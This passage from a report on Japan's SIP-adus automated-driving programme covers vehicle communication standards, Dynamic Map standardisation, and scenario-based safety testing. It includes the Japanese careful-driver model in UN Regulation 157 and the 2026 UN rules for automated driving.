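Even if automation prevents accidents, people may not buy enough of it. Uchida and the economist Hiroaki Miyoshi of Doshisha University, writing in the same volume as Amano, gave the example of automatic emergency braking. When a car with this system stops in time, the car in front benefits more than the one whose owner paid for the equipment. Buyers have little reason to pay for other people's safety, so Miyoshi and Uchida concluded that governments would need to offer incentives.

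They also compared how strongly the car industry affects the rest of the economy in Japan, Germany and the United States. The effect was largest in Japan, so it had the most to gain or lose if automation changed how many cars people buy.

The joint research with Germany took up both the spread of automated driving and its public acceptance. At the 2021 breakout workshop, the researchers discussed a German draft of five factors that might affect how fast it spreads:

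- where people live;
- the supply of roads;
- public transport;
- the cost of driving;
- the strength of the domestic car industry.

Researchers from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology argued that acceptance should include the views of experts and policymakers as well as the public. One of them suggested studying the Japanese government's decisions on automated driving. Participants also said that field tests often do not lead to a working service, which was awkward for a programme that had spent heavily on trials.

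The two teams wrote most of their book in the first half of 2022 and planned to publish it in early 2023. It has chapters on travel in both countries, Japanese policy, the market for automated ride-hailing, and public acceptance. The last chapter compares Germany and Japan on nine points, including what people expect of automated driving, the attitude of the car industry, and which services are likely to come first. The SIP-adus account of the book lists these subjects but not the conclusions, so it is evidence of sustained joint work but not of any particular difference between the two countries.

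### Two kinds of radio

Experts on connected vehicles had a harder task, because their governments were choosing between rival technologies. Dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) is related to Wi-Fi and lets cars exchange messages directly with each other and with roadside equipment. Cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X) is based on mobile phone technology and can work either directly or through a phone network. A car with only one of these technologies cannot decode direct messages sent using the other. The two also compete for the same radio frequencies, around 5.9 GHz.

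At first, dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) was well ahead of mobile networks as a way to connect vehicles. At the 2015 workshop, American speakers described trials of connected vehicles in New York, Tampa and Wyoming. In January 2017, the US government proposed requiring radios for communication between cars. By the 2017 workshop, European participants were bringing up 5G mobile networks, while the Americans were still reporting investment in DSRC.

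The dispute between supporters of DSRC and C-V2X was public by 2018. At a symposium in San Francisco that July, a speaker from the chipmaker Qualcomm reported that C-V2X had a longer range, and supporters of DSRC objected. The US Department of Transportation declared itself neutral. At the workshop in November, John Kenney of Toyota counted 5,315 DSRC roadside units in the United States, and Maxime Flament of the 5G Automotive Association presented the newest mobile technology. A year later, Kodo Shu of Huawei described a test of C-V2X in the Chinese city of Wuxi. No Europeans took part in that year's breakout workshop on connected vehicles.

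The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages radio frequencies in the United States, wanted to give part of the vehicle communication band to Wi-Fi. In July 2019, the head of the US highway agency promised to protect the band for road safety. By the 2021 workshop, the FCC had cut the share for vehicles from 75 to 30 MHz and planned to move them from DSRC to C-V2X. ITS America (the counterpart of ITS Japan) and others had sued. American panellists warned of interference from Wi-Fi and asked who would pay to replace the existing equipment, since most of the country's 6,000 roadside units and 18,000 connected vehicles used DSRC.

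In Europe, by contrast, the European Commission proposed common rules in 2019 that favoured short-range radio. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, blocked them that July, although the final SIP-adus report attributes the rejection to the European Parliament. Carmakers and road authorities went ahead without the rules, combining short-range radio for nearby messages with mobile networks for longer distances. By 2021, speakers at the workshop put the number of equipped vehicles in Europe at more than 500,000, about 28 times the American figure.

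Japan had not yet made its choice. Its communications ministry told the 2021 workshop that it was studying use of the 5.9 GHz band, and a SIP-adus task force was planning which communication methods to use and when. Hearing about the American and European disputes was therefore useful to Japan, although the meetings did nothing to settle them.

The American dispute has since ended in favour of C-V2X. A federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in August 2022, and in November 2024 the FCC adopted final rules that phase out DSRC. A carmaker that wants its cars to communicate directly with other cars in both the United States and Europe therefore still has to plan for two kinds of radio.

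## How far did Japanese work on maps and safety testing enter international rules?

Japan had the most success with safety testing. It proposed a computer model of an attentive human driver, which became part of UN Regulation No. 157, the first international regulation for Level 3 cars. On maps, ISO published a standard that SIP-adus had supported, but it covers only one part of the Dynamic Map. The workshop contributed little to either, because Japanese officials, carmakers and delegates negotiated the texts elsewhere. It contributed more directly to a joint white paper on safety testing, because European and Japanese experts settled the paper's contents at a breakout session in 2021.

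### The four layers of the Dynamic Map

The Dynamic Map sorts information by how quickly it changes:

- static data, such as lane lines and road edges, which rarely change;
- semi-static data, such as planned roadworks, which change over hours;
- semi-dynamic data, such as traffic jams, which change over minutes;
- dynamic data, such as traffic signals and the positions of nearby vehicles, which change over seconds.

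An automated car can work out its position by comparing the static layer with what its sensors detect. The other layers show things the sensors cannot detect yet, such as a blocked lane around a bend.

Satoru Nakajo of the University of Tokyo, writing about the international work on maps in the same volume as Amano, said the team first picked 34 static features. After talks with foreign map companies, it chose five to harmonise internationally. The next year it cut the basic list to 14, using data requirements from Japanese carmakers. The features it hoped to harmonise included lane lines, stop lines and pedestrian crossings.

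### How to say which lane

Two companies' maps of the same road can differ by a metre or more. If a traffic service sends only the coordinates of a fallen box, a car with a different map may place the box in the wrong lane. ISO 17572-4, published in April 2020, deals with this problem by offering two methods for describing positions relative to the road.

Suppose the box lies in the middle of a three-lane road with lanes 3.5 metres wide. The first method identifies the stretch of road and counts lanes, so it places the box in the second lane from the left. The second method measures from a reference point that both maps contain. If that point is on the left edge of the road, the box might be 85 metres further along and 5.25 metres to the right.

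Counting lanes is enough to report a lane closure. An offset can also show where in the lane the box lies, but only if both maps include the reference point. Agreement on basic map features therefore matters for location messages too.

Nakajo lists ISO 17572-4 among the projects that SIP-adus supported with members of ISO's working group on map data, but he does not say how much of the text came from Japan. The programme also supported ISO 22726, which is closer to the Dynamic Map as a whole because it covers static and changing data. ISO published the first part, on static maps, in 2023 and left changing data to a second part. The first part is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing.

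### Map makers and open tests

Many map formats come from industry groups, so SIP-adus also worked with the Open AutoDrive Forum, where such groups coordinate their specifications. SIP-adus attended the forum in Beijing in October 2016, and the forum met ISO's map group in France in July 2017. The forum then held its eighth meeting in Tokyo in the week of the 2017 workshop. The workshop made that meeting easier to arrange, and many map experts attended both.

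The field operational tests let foreign companies try the Japanese maps. The tests began around Tokyo in October 2017, according to Sugimoto and Kuzumaki (2019) in *SIP-adus*. The programme translated its specifications into English and prepared map data for more than 700 kilometres of road. Nakajo counts 21 participating organisations, including major German and Japanese carmakers and suppliers. Some of them may have tested displays and controls instead of maps, since his list covers both.

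Participants got the map data and the equipment for connected services free but paid for everything else. In return, Amano wrote, they had to use the shared resources, submit evaluation reports and join discussions meant to speed up standardisation. This gave SIP-adus more detailed feedback than it could get from a conference talk. However, neither Amano nor Nakajo names a standard that changed as a result, and Nakajo wrote in 2018 that relations with similar work abroad were only beginning.

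By 2021 the exchange had become more practical. Twelve people attended that year's breakout workshop on maps. According to SIP-adus, the foreign participants asked for the results of Japanese tests that sent live information to cars along a preset route. The Japanese side was promised early access to the latest version of ADASIS, an industry format for passing map data to a car's driving systems.

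### Why test mileage is not enough

Serious crashes are so rare that a company would have to drive a very long distance to show that its system causes fewer of them than people do. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) cites an estimate of about 17.7 billion kilometres. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need about 400 years to cover that distance. Engineers would have to repeat the test after changing the system, and the cars might still not encounter some dangerous combinations of traffic and weather.

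Scenario-based testing starts with dangerous situations. Engineers first describe one in words, such as "a car cuts in from the next lane". They then use measurements of real traffic to set ranges for the speeds and distances involved. Finally, they pick exact values and run the test in simulation, on a track or on the road.

The carmakers' association groups the situations by what goes wrong:

- the sensors fail to detect something correctly;
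- another road user does something dangerous;
- the car cannot control its own movement, for example on a slippery road.

Two Japanese projects worked on different parts of this method. SAKURA, the industry ministry's project, dealt mainly with other road users and used traffic data to set realistic ranges. DIVP, a SIP-adus project, simulated cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A simulated cut-in is a weak test of safety if it assumes that the car always detects the other vehicle. DIVP let engineers study what happens when, for example, rain produces false signals.

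The association argues that its method yields a finite and comprehensive set of scenarios, but the first edition, in 2020, covered only motorway-type roads. The association added ordinary roads in 2023 and pedestrian scenarios in 2026. The method also leaves out situations that are not yet dangerous, such as driving behind a truck whose load looks likely to fall, because the association considers anticipation a matter for competition between companies. A careful human driver would probably drop back from that truck, so the method does not test part of careful driving.

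### Japan's driver in UN Regulation No. 157

In 2019 WP.29 agreed that automated vehicles must not cause injuries or deaths that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It left open how to decide which crashes are preventable, and Japan proposed running each scenario with a computer model of an attentive human driver. The automated system must avoid every crash that the model avoids, but regulators treat the remaining crashes as unpreventable and do not fail the system for them.

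Japan proposed a traffic disturbance scenario for a regulation on automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which at first could take over the driving on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts WP.29, names Japan as the source of the *Proposal for ALKS traffic disturbance scenario* (2021). Japan probably wrote the proposal before 2021, because the *Comments on proposal for traffic disturbance test scenarios for ALKS* (2019), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), date from December 2019.

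In February 2020 the UN group on validation methods submitted the scenarios as a draft appendix, according to UNECE's *Automated Lane Keeping systems (ALKS): Proposal for draft Appendix to Annex 4* (2020). Japan's expert then presented it to the working party on automated vehicles. UNECE's *ALKS* (2020) records that the Commission's expert wanted the values in the appendix to match those in the main text. Russia's expert asked for a clearer explanation of how the two related.

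WP.29 adopted the regulation in June 2020. For situations without a specific rule, it requires the system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the text on Lexploria, a legal database. The regulation refers to an appendix for guidance on applying this standard. Japan's draft had used the word "attentive", so the final phrase may have come from someone else.

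### One cut-in, step by step

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) sets out the values in the Japanese driver model. In one example, a car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car ahead in the next lane, travelling at 30 km/h, starts to move across. The gap between them shrinks by 8.33 metres every second. The model driver starts to notice the cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.

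| What the model driver does | Time | Distance by which the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives the risk | 0.4 s | 3.3 m |
| Moves to the brake | 0.75 s | 6.3 m |
| Brakes with increasing force, up to 7.6 m/s² | 0.6 s | 4.5 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 0.8 s | 2.4 m |
| Total | 2.55 s | 16.5 m |

If the gap is 20 metres at the start, the model driver avoids the other car with 3.5 metres to spare, so the automated system must avoid it too. If the gap is 14 metres, the model driver hits the other car, and the crash counts as unpreventable under the guidance. The calculation leaves out the slight slowing when the driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, which would reduce the necessary gap by about half a metre.

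The main text of the regulation has its own rule for cut-ins, which applies once the other car is 30 centimetres inside the lane. The system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at the current closing speed *v* in metres per second, is more than:

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

In this example the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. If the other car is 1.9 metres wide and crosses at 1 metre per second from a lane 3.5 metres wide, the model driver's 16.5 metres shrinks to about 10.5 metres by the time this rule applies. If the gap at that moment is 9.5 metres, the system must avoid a crash that the model driver could not.

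### Is the model careful enough?

European researchers Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020) presented the JRC's view at the November 2020 workshop in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems. Raising the level of ambition*. They found the Japanese method transparent and simple but said it lacked proper validation. They also objected that it took no account of better technology. If a computer can react faster than a person, a human standard would allow crashes that the computer could have prevented.

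They suggested adding a second test, based on physical laws and the capabilities of the technology, and treating a crash as unpreventable only if it was unpreventable under both tests. The regulation later included a second driver model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which Mattas helped to develop. It brakes gently when the risk is small and harder as the risk grows. The amended regulation therefore contains both a Japanese and a European model of a careful driver. WP.29 also raised the regulation's maximum speed to 130 km/h in June 2022, according to UNECE's *UN R157* (2022).

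The workshop publicized this disagreement, which had begun earlier. WP.29 had adopted the regulation five months before the talk, and the JRC had sent its comments to the UN group almost a year before. The 2020 workshop had no breakout sessions where the two sides could have worked on a compromise.

Olleja and colleagues later tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from the United States in which another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. They reconstructed the events and replaced the driver's reaction with each model's. The Japanese model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three cases. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked much earlier than the drivers, and the researchers thought it might be too cautious.

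The sample was somewhat biased against the models because it contained only events in which the human driver had avoided a crash. The bias was probably small, since only three of the 685 cut-ins the researchers started from had ended in a crash. Three crashes still count against a model meant to represent a competent driver, particularly as the regulation gives no reasons for the values it uses.

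### Test methods and joint work

ISO published ISO 34502 in November 2022. The standard has a wider scope than the driver model and sets out a whole process for scenario-based safety evaluation, initially for motorway-type roads. Japan led the drafting, and the standard uses the same three groups of problems as the carmakers' association: sensing, traffic and vehicle control. It gives guidance for developers, whereas a carmaker needs approval under Regulation 157 to sell a lane keeping system in countries that apply the regulation.

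VIVID, the simulation partnership with Germany, connected DIVP with the German project VIVALDI. At the 2021 breakout workshop, the partners agreed to form small teams of engineers on particular subjects and to plan how to bring their results into the OpenX standards of ASAM, an association that publishes data formats for simulation. Companies that use the same formats can run each other's scenarios without rewriting them. The workshop report names no standards that had yet resulted from the agreement.

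The workshop contributed most to the white paper with HEADSTART, the European project on safety testing. SIP-adus traces the discussions to 2018, two years before the regular meetings began. At the November 2021 breakout, about 30 experts from HEADSTART, SAKURA and SIP-adus went through the draft section by section. They agreed on the contents and planned to publish the paper by the end of December. The paper compared European and Japanese methods and recommended where to harmonise them, but it did not bind either side.

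### Who deserves the credit?

Much of the Japanese work on safety began outside the workshop. A panel of the industry ministry, METI, whose members included executives from Honda and Nissan and the president of the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI), had its own working group on safety evaluation. Olleja and colleagues trace the driver model to the carmakers' association, whose framework also has a section on simulations for Regulation 157. At WP.29, Japanese officials co-chaired or vice-chaired groups on subjects including validation methods and cybersecurity, according to slides published by SIP-adus.

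These people would have met even without the workshop. They also had a commercial reason to agree on rules quickly, because in November 2020 Japan became the first country to approve a Level 3 car, made by Honda.

The organisers judged the workshop a success. Amano wrote that SIP-adus had gained recognition and built a network of experts, which he called a unique achievement for a Japanese community with a reputation for being closed. According to the report on the 2021 workshop, the event increased Japan's presence in the industry. Neither account is independent, and neither covers whether discussions there changed foreign delegates' positions on a rule. The JRC's talk is more useful evidence because it came from a foreign participant. It shows that Europeans took the Japanese proposal seriously, but they had been studying it through the UN.

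### The 2026 UN rules

In June 2026 WP.29 approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, not just lane keeping. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists a new UN Regulation, No. 185, and a separate Global Technical Regulation. The two belong to different international agreements. Under the first agreement, countries such as Japan and the EU members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The second agreement also includes the United States and China, which put the rules into their national systems.

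Japan co-chaired the group that drafted both texts. Its representative explained in March that they rely less on fixed tests than on evidence from the manufacturer, as UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records. A company must:

- run an audited system for managing safety;
- present a documented argument that its vehicle is safe, known as a safety case;
- monitor and report on the vehicle's performance once it is on the road.

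The new rules keep the idea of a "competent and careful human driver", but the Japanese method is now only one way to apply it. In UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed guidance that would let manufacturers either compare the system with a model driver or judge its behaviour directly, provided they explain their choice.

Other countries also claim credit for the 2026 rules. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) names China, the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan as joint leaders, and says China played a leading role. The UN session reports credit the working groups and their chairs and do not mention SIP-adus. Differences between markets may also remain, since UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that China was preparing a national regulation with additional, more detailed requirements.

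Japanese institutions are still looking for foreign partners in safety testing. In November 2026 JARI signed an agreement with AstaZero, a Swedish proving ground, to improve methods for testing automated driving. RISE's *Sweden and Japan Strengthen Cooperation on Safer Automated Driving* describes plans for joint research and access to test sites but does not mention SIP-adus. A JARI researcher, Jacobo Antona-Makoshi, did speak about safety assurance at the 2021 SIP-adus workshop. That connection may have helped, but a vehicle research institute has its own reasons to work with a foreign proving ground.
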